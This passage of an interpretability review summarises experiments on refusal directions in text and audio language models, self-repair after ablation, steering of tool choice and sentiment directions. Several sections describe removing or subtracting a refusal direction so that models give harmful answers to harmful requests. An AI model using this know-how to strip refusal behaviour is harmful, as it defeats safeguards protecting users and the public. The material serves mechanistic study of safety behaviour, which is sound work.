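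To separate them, Cheng and colleagues ran each model twice for every token it generated, once without steering and once with it. They used the attention weights from the unsteered run in the steered run, so the added vector could change what the heads copied but not where they attended. In a second experiment, they fixed the values instead and let the weights change. They also subtracted the vector only where it directly enters the values or the feed-forward blocks. The table lists the percentage of harmless requests that the models still answered with a refusal vector added. The last column averages the loss of effect over this test and the reverse test, where they subtracted the vector on harmful requests.

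| Part kept free of the vector's influence | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average loss of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% | – |
| Attention weights | 3% | 14% | 7% | 8.83% |
| Values | 57% | 99% | 49% | 64% |
| Values, direct influence only | 35% | 89% | 19% | 47% |
| Feed-forward blocks, direct influence only | 29% | 53% | 62% | 45.17% |

Steering worked almost as well as before when the attention weights were fixed. With fixed values, the vector had little effect, and Llama answered 99% of the harmless requests. The vector therefore acts mainly through what the heads copy. The losses in the table add up to more than 100%, so these routes interact and the percentages are not shares of a whole.

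The added vector's direct contribution through a head's values is the same for every prompt, apart from a scaling factor, because it depends only on the vector and the head's weights. Cheng and colleagues computed this contribution for individual heads and looked up which words it promotes. One head in layer 16 of Gemma consistently promoted words similar to "forbidden". Some heads promoted intelligible words even when the words promoted by the steering vector itself made no sense.

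Cheng and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of connections between components that carries the effect. About 10% of the connections after the steered layer reproduced 85% of the change in logit difference. They repeated the search in Gemma and Llama with two more vectors, one trained on examples of the desired answers and one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Each vector also worked through the connections found for the others. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

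The vectors' entries suggest how such dissimilar vectors can have a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues zeroed about 85% of the entries in Gemma and 96% in Llama and kept most of the effect. The entries that mattered overlapped across the three vectors far more than expected by chance, while the others differed. Low cosine similarity can therefore come largely from entries that have little influence on refusal.

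Distinct directions in a cone therefore need not correspond to distinct mechanisms. However, the three vectors were not perpendicular or trained to be representationally independent, and directions that are representationally independent might still work through different mechanisms. The connections also describe how a model responds to an added vector, since Cheng and colleagues compared steered and unsteered runs on the same prompt. A model that refuses a harmful request without steering may rely on attention weights that adding the vector would not be expected to change.

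## Refusing spoken requests: restoring one number per prompt

An audio language model is a text model with a speech front end. An encoder turns the recording into vectors, and a small network called the projector converts them into input for the text model. Developers usually start from a text model that already refuses harmful requests. Foo and Lee asked whether the refusal of a spoken request depends on the front end or the text model. They removed one direction at one site at a time. In a further test, they put back the number that this had removed.

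### Matched requests and a first-token margin

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three public test sets and converted them to speech with a synthesiser. Each request is paired with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request for malware is paired with a question about how incident responders contain malware. This pairing makes a direction less likely to separate the groups by topic. However, the groups also differ in wording, because the harmless requests come from templates and the harmful ones are ordinary commands.

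The outcome is a margin computed from the model's scores for the first token of its reply. Let *R* be a fixed list of refusal openers, such as "I'm", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", *C* a list of compliant openers, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and *z*<sub>t</sub> the logit of token *t*. The margin is

*G* = log Σ<sub>t in R</sub> exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>) − log Σ<sub>t in C</sub> exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>).

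*G* is a logit difference between two groups of words, refusal openers and compliant openers. At *G* = 0 the groups are equally likely. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the study's main model, *G* averaged 6.85 for harmful requests, a value at which a refusal opener is about 940 times as likely as a compliant one.

At each layer, the direction is the difference between the mean states at the last position of the prompt for harmful and harmless requests. Foo and Lee computed it from ten categories and tested it on 238 pairs from the other four: drugs, hacking, biological and chemical threats, and fraud.

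### Removal at one site at a time

Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction from text models at every layer. Foo and Lee removed theirs at every token position, but at only one layer per run. The table shows how much the margin changed on harmful requests from the held-out categories.

| Site in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change of the margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
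| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any of these sites. Removal at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so the model was about equally likely to open with a refusal or with compliance. When Foo and Lee held out one category at a time instead, removal at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.53.

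Setting the encoder's whole output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test on 16 recordings. The margin therefore depends on the audio, even though changing the directions that Foo and Lee tested at the projector had only a small effect.

The layer-16 direction seems to come largely from the text model. Foo and Lee computed a second direction from the same requests in written form, and removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the audio direction. Removing the audio direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The model may be transcribing the speech internally, since each recording is a word-for-word reading of a written prompt. Shared wording doesn't fully explain the results, because the effect was still 75% as large on 47 paraphrased recordings.

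### The scalar rescue

The experiment that restores the removed number has four steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and record the coordinate *a* = *d·h* of the state at the last position after layer 16.
2. Run it again, remove the direction at every position after layer 16, and rescale each state to its original length.
3. Repeat the removal, but then add *a* times *d* to the state at every position.
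4. Compute the recovery, (*G*<sub>rescued</sub> − *G*<sub>removed</sub>) / (*G*<sub>original</sub> − *G*<sub>removed</sub>).

The average recovery was 0.950, compared with 0.000 for a random coordinate. Recovery here is measured between two runs of the same harmful request, with and without the removal, whereas recovery as defined earlier compares two different inputs. The 0.950 is therefore not evidence that the direction carries 95% of refusal.

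The algebra largely guarantees a high value. The original state at the last position is *ad* + *h*<sub>⊥</sub>, where *h*<sub>⊥</sub> is the component perpendicular to the direction *d*. Removal deletes *ad* and scales *h*<sub>⊥</sub> by a factor ρ to keep the state's length the same. The rescue adds *ad* back, giving *ad* + ρ*h*<sub>⊥</sub>, which differs from the original state only by the factor ρ.

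In the following example, states have two entries and the direction is the first axis. The recorded coordinate is 3.

| Position | Original state | After removal | After the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | (3, 4) | (0, 5) | (3, 5) |
| An earlier one | (1, 2) | (0, 2.24) | (3, 2.24) |

At the last position, the only remaining error is the stretched second entry. This error is usually smaller in a real state, where one coordinate accounts for less of the length. If the coordinate is a fifth of the length, the rest grows by only 2%. At earlier positions, the rescue inserts the wrong number, because it uses the last position's coordinate everywhere.

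The model computes its first output token from the state at the last position. Once that state is almost back to normal, the margin should be too, for nearly any direction whose removal lowered it. Even a direction whose removal lowered the margin by only 0.5 could have a recovery of 0.95, since the rescue would return most of that 0.5. The random control doesn't restore the margin because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the removed one, so adding a coordinate along it can't replace what is missing.

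The rescue supports two narrower conclusions. First, the margin fell because the coordinate was missing, not because of the rescaling, which the rescue leaves in place. Second, the incorrect coordinates at earlier positions did little harm, so the layers after 16 apparently depend little on them to produce the first token.

A rescue is more informative if another part of the state stays missing. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies models with several parallel residual streams, removing two streams and restoring only one to test whether it can work without the other. For refusal, a comparable test would use the one-direction patch defined earlier to put a harmful request's coordinate into the run on its harmless partner, leaving everything else from the harmless run.

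### Adding the direction to harmless requests

Foo and Lee tested a closely related patch. They scaled the layer-16 direction to match the distance between the average harmful and harmless states in the training data, then added it to the states of harmless requests. This raised the margin by 7.24, while random directions lowered it by 0.24.

This is better evidence of sufficiency than the rescue, because the procedure does not guarantee the result. The rest of each state still comes from a harmless request, and the change along one direction is enough to push the first token strongly towards refusal. The strength of the change is also natural on average, unlike that of Shih and colleagues' steering vectors.

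A recovery figure still can't be calculated from this result. Foo and Lee report how much the harmless requests' margin rose but not where it started, so there is no total difference to divide by. They also added the same amount to every prompt, so the test shows that an average-sized shift is effective, but not whether this coordinate mediates differences between individual requests.

### What else the direction contains

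To check how much the templates influenced the result, Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse safe requests. Removing the new direction at layer 16 changed the margin by −1.79, a quarter of the original effect. At layer 8 the change was −0.03, so removal still had a much larger effect at layer 16.

The difference in wording may explain much of this drop. The resemblance between XSTest prompts and harmful ones may also contribute. If a model is already inclined to refuse XSTest prompts, subtracting their average state would cancel part of the refusal signal. In tests with two other synthetic voices, removing the direction lowered the margin by about 2.9 on XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 6.75 and 7.58 on its unsafe prompts. The direction is therefore also active on some safe requests.

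A stricter control than random directions also weakens the claim that the direction is specific. Foo and Lee split harmless prompts into two groups, computed the difference between the groups' means, and removed that direction. Over eight such splits, the absolute change in the margin averaged 0.47 and was at most 1.89. The original effect of 7.10 is far above this range, but the refitted direction's effect of 1.79 is within it. Foo and Lee call their direction "refusal-linked" and do not claim that it represents harmfulness alone.

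### Readable at layer 8, but is it used there?

Foo and Lee also used the AUROC to measure how well the coordinate alone separates harmful from harmless requests. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher coordinate than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was at least 0.997 at every layer of the text model where they intervened. The coordinate thus separates the requests almost perfectly at layer 8, yet removal there had about one seventieth of the effect of removal at layer 16.

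The formula for a one-direction patch allows for this, since a classifier measures only how much the inputs differ along the direction, not how sensitive the output is to it. The templates probably also made classification easier, since the coordinate could separate the two groups by their wording.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two factors within a single probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They split the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features twice, by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped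 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

But the layer-8 result does not show that the model ignores the contrast there, because the information can survive the removal of one direction, as Jiang showed with the fact stored twice. To remove more of the information, Jiang fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this up to 100 times. On two tasks that require a running state, small models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when Jiang removed a single direction. Removing the whole set eliminated 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 4%.

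In Jiang's pretrained models, the layer where a probe worked best also differed from the layer where removing its direction did the most damage. In a 12-layer model, a probe for bracket depth worked best at layer 11, but removing its direction lowered accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points on average. The layer-8 result in Qwen2.5-Omni therefore shows only that the margin doesn't depend on that one coordinate at that layer.

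### Self-repair

A weak effect at an early layer could also mean that later layers compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it by comparing what a component adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the component's output is replaced. If an attention head adds 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3.

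Self-repair can be large, but it is erratic. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of individual layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe three heads in GPT-2 small that supply the right name in sentences about two people. Removing all three lowers the margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Rushing and Nanda found that the size of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

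There is some evidence of self-repair in refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of autoencoder features whose removal makes a model comply with harmful requests. They found 110 such features in Llama 3.1 8B, but 77 were inactive on the requests for which the search had selected them. When the researchers removed only the active features, the number of requests that received harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 of 861. They conclude that some inactive features switch on when others are removed.

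Foo and Lee tested for self-repair, in which later layers restore what the model loses at layer 8, by removing the directions of layers 8 to 15 together. Removing the direction again at each later layer should prevent the repair. The margin fell by 6.01, which is 85% of the layer-16 effect in the same run. But removal at layer 15 alone already has a large effect, so the result could come mostly from that layer. Stopping at layer 13 would have been a cleaner test.

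Removing a direction at every layer can still leave part of a behaviour intact. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model to stop later layers from writing it again. The unwanted behaviour fell from 21 to 9 of 50 answers in one test and from 23 to 5 in another.

#### Compensation without a repair mechanism

A coordinate can also return after removal without any component reacting to the loss. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied the direction of the average state in the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2. Every layer adds a small amount along this direction, so the coordinate builds up again after removal at one layer. Normalisation has a similar effect, because models rescale their states before using them. When a removal shortens a state, the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing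 and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation is a Dose* that most apparent self-repair comes from components that were already counteracting the removed signal. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference looks like self-repair even though no backup component took over.

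A single removal can't distinguish this counterweight from a backup that switches on, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the change. They worked with pairs of true and false statements and controlled the activation of one or two neurons that carry about half of the model's verdict. They express each setting as a dose λ:

activation = *m* − λΔ/2,

where *m* is the midpoint between the two statements' activations and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If a later component is a counterweight, its contribution *E* to the verdict should follow a straight line,

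*E*(λ) = *b* + γλ,

with a constant *b* and a negative slope γ. A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and only then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components in four models. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to the components' contributions at three doses predicted their contributions at two new doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent observations in unmodified models. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added, and does so more strongly when the previous layer adds more.

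Setting an activation to zero delivers a dose that the experimenter did not choose. If a neuron's activation is 6 for one statement and 4 for its partner, the midpoint is 5 and zero corresponds to a dose of −5. That is far outside the natural range of −1 to 1, and the dose would differ for another pair. Two studies could therefore measure different amounts of self-repair in the same model just because their activations lie at different distances from zero.

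Foo and Lee's two main results allow a rough estimate of their dose. Removal changed the margin by −7.10, and adding one average difference between harmful and harmless requests changed it by +7.24. If the margin responds equally to both changes, the dose is near −1 and zero lies close to the typical coordinate of a harmless request. Removal was then close to patching from an average harmless request.

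Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on one kind of task and on the name-completion heads in GPT-2, and they mention refusal only as a conjecture. The linear relationship holds only within the natural range. They also accept that a component with no effect in the intact model could switch on after a removal. Prakash and colleagues' silent refusal features look like such a case, but autoencoders set weak activations to zero, which could make a gradual response look sudden.

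### From the margin to the written answer

Foo and Lee repeated the removal in other audio models and had a classifier judge whether the full answers were harmful. The table lists the four models they tested on held-out categories. The third column is the sum of the first two, and is only approximate because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs.

| Model | Margin before | Change after removal | Approximate margin after | Refusals that became harmful answers |
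|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.5 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.4 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.2 | 0% |

The changes are of similar size, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers ranges from 0 to 75%. The starting margin explains part of this range, because Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 favoured refusal so strongly that they probably still did after the removal. The starting margin does not explain the order within each half of the table, since Voxtral ended with a lower margin than Qwen2.5-Omni but gave fewer harmful answers.

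The margin is also least reliable near zero, where most margins fall after the removal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, its sign matched the judged answer in 97% of cases when the margin was above 3 or below −3, but in only 70% of cases after the removal.

A model can also stop using its usual refusal phrase without complying. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed one component of the refusal direction at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Before the removal, all answers to harmful requests were formal refusals. Afterwards, 75% still were, 15% deflected the request, for example by calling it dangerous, and 10% were neither. A test that checks answers against a list of opening words could count a deflection as a change of decision.

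Models that reason in writing before they answer have even more text between the first token and the decision. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) changed such a model's state at the end of the user's instruction to steer it away from refusal. Compliance reached 39% when the model's original reasoning was held fixed, and 70% under the same kind of steering when the reasoning was suppressed. The written reasoning had been pushing the model back towards refusal, and steering at the end of the instruction could not change that text.

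## Choosing a tool: how much of the difference lies along one direction

The refusal studies show that a change along one direction can alter a model's behaviour, but they do not measure how much of the difference between two requests lies along that direction. Wu and colleagues measured this for tool choice. Developers often give a language model a list of tools, such as functions that look up the weather or send an email. The model calls a tool by writing its name and inputs, called arguments, and a separate program runs it. Wu and colleagues tested whether a change along one direction makes the model call a different tool.

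### From example requests to a steering direction

The main experiment uses a list of 15 tools with three requests for each, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for the weather tool. The prompt contains the list, the request and the opening of the answer, so the model continues with the name of a tool. For each tool, Wu and colleagues average the states at the last token of the prompt over two of the requests to get the tool vector. They keep the third request for testing.

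Let *t*<sub>a</sub> and *t*<sub>b</sub> be the vectors of tools a and b. To steer a request for tool a towards tool b, Wu and colleagues change its state *h* at the last prompt token to

*h* + α(*t*<sub>b</sub> − *t*<sub>a</sub>).

They do this once, before the model writes anything. With 15 tools, there are 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of source and target tools.

The main steering strength is α = 0.7, so the added vector is shorter than the distance between the two tool vectors, and steering here does not rely on unnaturally large changes. If each tool vector came from a single request, and the test used the request that produced *t*<sub>a</sub> with α = 1, then *h* would equal *t*<sub>a</sub>, the new state would be exactly *t*<sub>b</sub>, and steering would be a whole-state patch.

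### How often the call changes

The success rates of 56 to 78% given earlier come from steering eight models at their last layer. Gemma 3 4B had the lowest rate, writing the target's full name on 118 of 210 pairs. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B had the highest, with 163 pairs each. Without steering, no model named the target on more than three pairs.

These rates are less precise than rates from 210 independent trials would be, because the pairs reuse the same 15 requests and 15 tools. For Gemma 3 4B, resampling both the requests and the tools gives a 95% interval of 35 to 77%. The results also depend on which request is held out for testing. Gemma's count was 119 in a rerun with each tool's third request held out, but 80 when Wu and colleagues held out the first instead.

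Steering was less reliable with real APIs, which programs use to access online services. The table shows how many of 30 trials reached the exact target on two customer-service lists from the τ-bench benchmark and on a list from ToolBench, a large collection of web APIs.

| Model | τ-bench airline | τ-bench retail | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 23 | 15 | 9 |
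| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 17 | 8 |

These trials also reuse the requests that produced the tool vectors, so they are an easier test than the main experiment. In 58 of the 62 ToolBench failures, the model wrote the target's first word and then completed a different name. The ToolBench list has three APIs from each subject area, and those three names start with the same word. A direction computed from the averages of whole subject areas produced the same output as the steering direction on at least 28 of 30 pairs in each model. One change at the end of the prompt may therefore have selected only the subject area. When Wu and colleagues steered at every generated token, the steering direction reached the exact API on 33, 55 and 47 of 90 trials in the three models, compared with 22, 34 and 21 for the subject-area direction.

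A successful switch directly changes only the tool's name. The model then usually writes arguments that suit the new tool, but it does so about as often when Wu and colleagues write the new name into the prompt, so the arguments seem to follow from the name. When they used the same method to try to change an argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris", all 30 attempts failed, though they intervened only at the last prompt token.

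### Splitting the difference between two requests

The tool call changes abruptly as the strength increases, so a switch rate does not show how much of the choice depends on the direction. In a smaller test with 20 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B switched on none of them at a strength of 0.3, on 40% at 0.5 and on all at 0.7. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured the logit difference between the first tokens of the two tools' names.

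They took two prompts of equal length that ask for different tools and recorded the difference Δ between their states at the last prompt token. Let *d* be the steering direction for these tools, scaled to length 1. They then added one of four vectors to the state of the first prompt:

1. The whole difference, Δ. This is the whole-state patch.
2. The part of the difference along the direction, (*d*·Δ)*d*. This is the one-direction patch.
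3. The remainder, Δ − (*d*·Δ)*d*.
4. A vector in a random direction, with the same length as the part along *d*.

The direction came from requests other than the two in the test. If it had come from those two, it could have contained much of Δ by construction. Wu and colleagues also didn't train the direction to change the output, which avoids the problem that some trained directions move the output further than the whole-state patch does.

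The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two runs each change recovered, as a percentage averaged over 16 to 24 pairs per model. The last column shows how much of Δ's length lies along the direction.

| Model and layer | Whole difference | Along the direction | Remainder | Random | Length along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 16 | 31 | 11 | 15 | 1.4 | 46 |
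| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 76 | 35 | 20 | −0.8 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 33 (last) | 100 | 48 | 48 | −3.1 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 38 | 87 | 73 | 15 | −1.2 | 86 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 70 | 52 | 24 | 0.7 | 77 |
| Qwen 3 8B, layer 24 | 78 | 61 | 16 | −2.8 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 68 | 42 | 27 | 0.2 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 (last) | 100 | 72 | 29 | 5.3 | 80 |

At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, patching the whole state recovers 76% of the logit difference. The other 24% does not pass through this state. Patching only the part along the direction recovers 35%, which is 46% of the whole-state patch's effect (35/76) and leaves a gap of 41 points. Patching only the rest of the state recovers 20%, so the other 21 points of the gap appear only when both parts change together.

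Later layers respond nonlinearly to the two parts, so the parts' separate recoveries do not add up to that of the whole difference. Their total can also be larger than the whole. At layer 24 of Qwen 3 4B, the parts recover 52% and 24%, a total of 76%, while the whole difference recovers 70%. At the last layer, the parts add up almost exactly, because only a normalisation step and the output weights follow. Patching the whole state there recovers 100% by construction, since the next token's scores depend only on that state.

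Wu and colleagues summarise the 29 layers, across five models, where patching the whole state recovered at least 20% of the logit difference. Patching only the part along the direction recovered 30 to 84% as much as the whole-state patch, and patching only the remainder recovered 17 to 49% as much. The random change moved the logit difference by at most 8.8% of its original size. The direction is therefore partially sufficient for the choice of tool. Wu and colleagues selected the layers using the same pairs, so these ranges describe layers where the whole-state patch already works.

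The remainder recovered less than the part along the direction at 26 of the 29 layers. The exceptions are all in Gemma 3 4B, where the remainder recovered slightly more at layers 16 and 18 and the same amount at the last layer.

The direction has a larger effect than the remainder even after adjusting for length. In the layer-20 example, the part of Δ along the direction is 67% as long as Δ. The remainder is perpendicular to it, so its length is about √(1 − 0.67²), or 74% of Δ's. The remainder is slightly longer but has little more than half the effect. Per unit of length, the direction had a larger effect than the remainder at all 29 layers. Its effect was at least 1.5 times as large at 23 layers, but less than 10% larger at two.

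The remainder could have an effect even if the model stores the choice between two tools along a single direction. With only a few example requests, each tool vector also reflects the wording of those requests, so the estimated direction is inexact and part of the signal for the tool ends up in the remainder. More examples improve the estimate. On a version of the list with new tool names, the average number of successful switches in Gemma 3 4B rose from 154 with one example per tool to 182 with eight. The remainder may also contain features of the individual request that affect the choice. The four-way patch does not divide the remainder, so it can't show whether two or three more directions would recover most of the missing effect.

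### A vector that reproduces the whole average gap

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) measured about 100% recovery for a related decision, whether to call a tool at all. They wrote pairs of programming requests that differ only in the verb. Qwen3-8B begins its reply with a marker that opens a tool call when the verb is one like "write", but answers in ordinary text when it is one like "discuss". They averaged the difference between the two states at layer 24 over 300 pairs and tested the resulting vector on 200 others.

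The marker's average logit was 32.28 for the first kind of request and 25.11 for the second, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector to the second kind raised the logit by 103% of the gap, to 32.50, and the model then called the tool every time. Subtracting it from the first kind lowered the logit by 104% of the gap and stopped every call.

This is consistent with the lower figures for choosing between tools, because the two experiments measure different things. Suppose the logit depends linearly on the state, with weights *w*. Patching the whole state of pair *i* then changes the logit by *w*·Δ<sub>i</sub>, and adding the average difference changes it by *w*·(average of Δ<sub>i</sub>), which equals the average effect of the individual patches however much the pairs differ. If the site carries the full effect, we should therefore expect an average recovery close to 100%. The four-way patch is stricter,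 because it starts from the difference within each pair and keeps only the part along a direction computed from other requests. Gong and colleagues' pairs also differ in just one word, which leaves less room for unrelated differences between the states.

The same vector had a weaker effect in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. A random vector of equal length changed at most 1.5% of these decisions.

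Whether to call a tool also seems partly separate from which tool to call. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), steering along one direction moved the rate of tool calls in five models from near zero to near one. The models still largely chose tools that suited the task.

### Does the direction only raise the score of a name?

A simpler explanation for the switches in Wu and colleagues' main experiment is that steering directly raised the logit of the target tool's name, without affecting how the model chooses a tool. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying the normalised final state by a row of output weights for that token. That row, adjusted for the normalisation, gives the token's output direction. Adding this direction at the last layer raises the token's logit directly, so a steering direction that overlaps with the output direction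 of the tool's name could have the same effect.

The overlap is small but well above chance. In the instruction-tuned models, the cosine similarity between the steering direction and the difference between the two tool names' output directions averaged 0.12 to 0.24, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. To test whether the overlap matters, Wu and colleagues removed the output directions of all the listed tools from the steering direction and restored its original length. They also steered with the target's output direction alone. The table shows how many of 210 switches succeeded at the last layer and at a middle layer where the two kinds of steering differ clearly. The last column comes from a separate run, in which the counts for the steering direction differed from those shown by at most three.

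| Model and layer | Steering direction | Output directions removed | Target's output direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 91 | 91 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 122 | 112 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 54 | 52 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 33 (last) | 120 | 1 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 35 (last) | 148 | 2 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 (last) | 126 | 0 | 159 |

At the middle layers, 92 to 100% of the switches remain after the removal, so the direction must act mainly through later layers, which turn the change into a higher score for the target's name. At the last layer, almost no switches remain, and the output direction alone works better than the steering direction. The simpler explanation therefore accounts for the last-layer results, including the headline rates of 56 to 78%. In all three models, writing the first token of the target's name into the answer also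 produced more switches than last-layer steering.

The change between these two patterns is gradual. At layer 26 of Gemma 3 4B, removing the difference between the two names' output directions reduces the number of switches from 118 to 59. Wu and colleagues chose the middle layers using the test requests in the table, which could exaggerate the contrast. But the steering direction also worked better than the target's output direction at these layers when they held out either of the other two requests.

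This control rules out a direct boost to the name, but the direction could still be tied to the name in earlier computations. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the tools new names with similar meanings and steered with the vectors from the original list. At the middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, these vectors produced the target's new name on 44 pairs, compared with 2 for a random direction. The counts were 13 and 1 in Qwen, and 27 and 4 in Llama. Most of these switches remained after the output directions of all old and new names were removed. However, vectors computed from the renamed list succeeded on more pairs: 126 in Gemma, 132 in Qwen and 60 in Llama. The middle-layer directions therefore carry some information about a tool beyond its name, but much of their effect depends on the names in the list.

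### Tools whose names begin alike

Steering at the last layer is also limited because no later layer processes the changed state, and the model uses it only to choose the next token. The intervention then affects the second token only through the first token the model wrote.

This is why last-layer steering cannot separate the four tools whose names begin with "get", as in the earlier example of `get_weather` and `get_news`. In the eight models, whenever a request for one of these four tools led to a name beginning with "get", the model completed the name of the requested tool. For any other request, "get" can lead to only one of the four names, because the text and the unmodified states are the same whichever of the four tools is the target.

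Wu and colleagues calculate the maximum number of successful switches from this behaviour:

- Each of the 11 tools with a unique first token can be the target from all 14 other tools, which gives 11 × 14 = 154 pairs.
- Each of these 11 tools can also be the source for at most one of the four "get" tools, which adds 11 pairs.
- The 12 pairs within the "get" group add none.

The total is 165 of 210 pairs, or 79%. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B, with 163 switches each, are two short of this maximum. Gemma 3 4B reaches only 118, so most of its failures have other causes. When Wu and colleagues gave every tool a name with a unique first token, the number of switches rose from 119 to 187 in Gemma 3 4B, from 150 to 188 in Qwen 3 4B and from 125 to 165 in Llama 3.1 8B.

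The ceiling does not apply to middle layers in the same way, because later tokens can attend to the changed state. Steering once at the middle layers still failed on all 12 pairs within the "get" group in the main test, but it steered some requests for other tools to two or more different "get" tools, which is impossible at the last layer. At a strength of 2, steering at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B succeeded on 188 pairs, above the last-layer maximum. However, Wu and colleagues ran no random control at this strength.

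Changing the position of the intervention worked better. Wu and colleagues wrote the shared beginning of the names into the prompt, computed new tool vectors at its last token and steered there. At the last layer, this succeeded on 36 of 36 trials within the "get" group in both Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and on 31 of 36 in Llama 3.1 8B. At the middle layers, it succeeded on only 0, 13 and 12, respectively. The last-layer successes could again come from raising the score of the next token, but they show that the original failures were due to the token position, so adding more directions at that position in the last layer could not have fixed them.

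## Sentiment: a trained direction that moves the answer more than the whole state does

In the tool experiments, patching one direction moved the output less than patching the whole state did, but some studies report the opposite. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched for a direction that represents whether a text is positive or negative. Their best direction had a recovery of 109.8%, where replacing the whole state counts as 100%. A part of a state can't contain more information than the whole, so when an experimenter has trained a direction to change the output, recovery must measure something other than how much information the direction contains.

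### Movie reviews and five ways to find a direction

Tigges and colleagues used a template to generate short reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In each review, the adjective and the verb are both positive or both negative, and the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". They used 55 adjectives to find directions and 30 others to test them.

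They used five methods to compute directions from the states at the adjective. Three are the difference of means, a linear probe and principal component analysis. The fourth, k-means, sorts the states into two clusters without using labels and takes the difference between the cluster centres. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), is the only one that uses the model's output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two directions was between 0.73 and 0.99.

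Tigges and colleagues patched a single direction between positive and negative reviews in Pythia-1.4b. They used the template and 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews. The table shows the percentage recovery and the percentage of answers that flipped, both for the best layer.

| Direction | Template: recovery | Template: flipped | Real reviews: recovery | Real reviews: flipped |
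|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 109.8 | 100 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
| DAS, two dimensions | 110.4 | 95.5 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2 | 95.5 | 35.9 | 39.4 |
| Difference of means | 73.9 | 81.8 | 27.5 | 17.4 |
| Linear probe | 71.1 | 86.4 | 30.8 | 16.8 |
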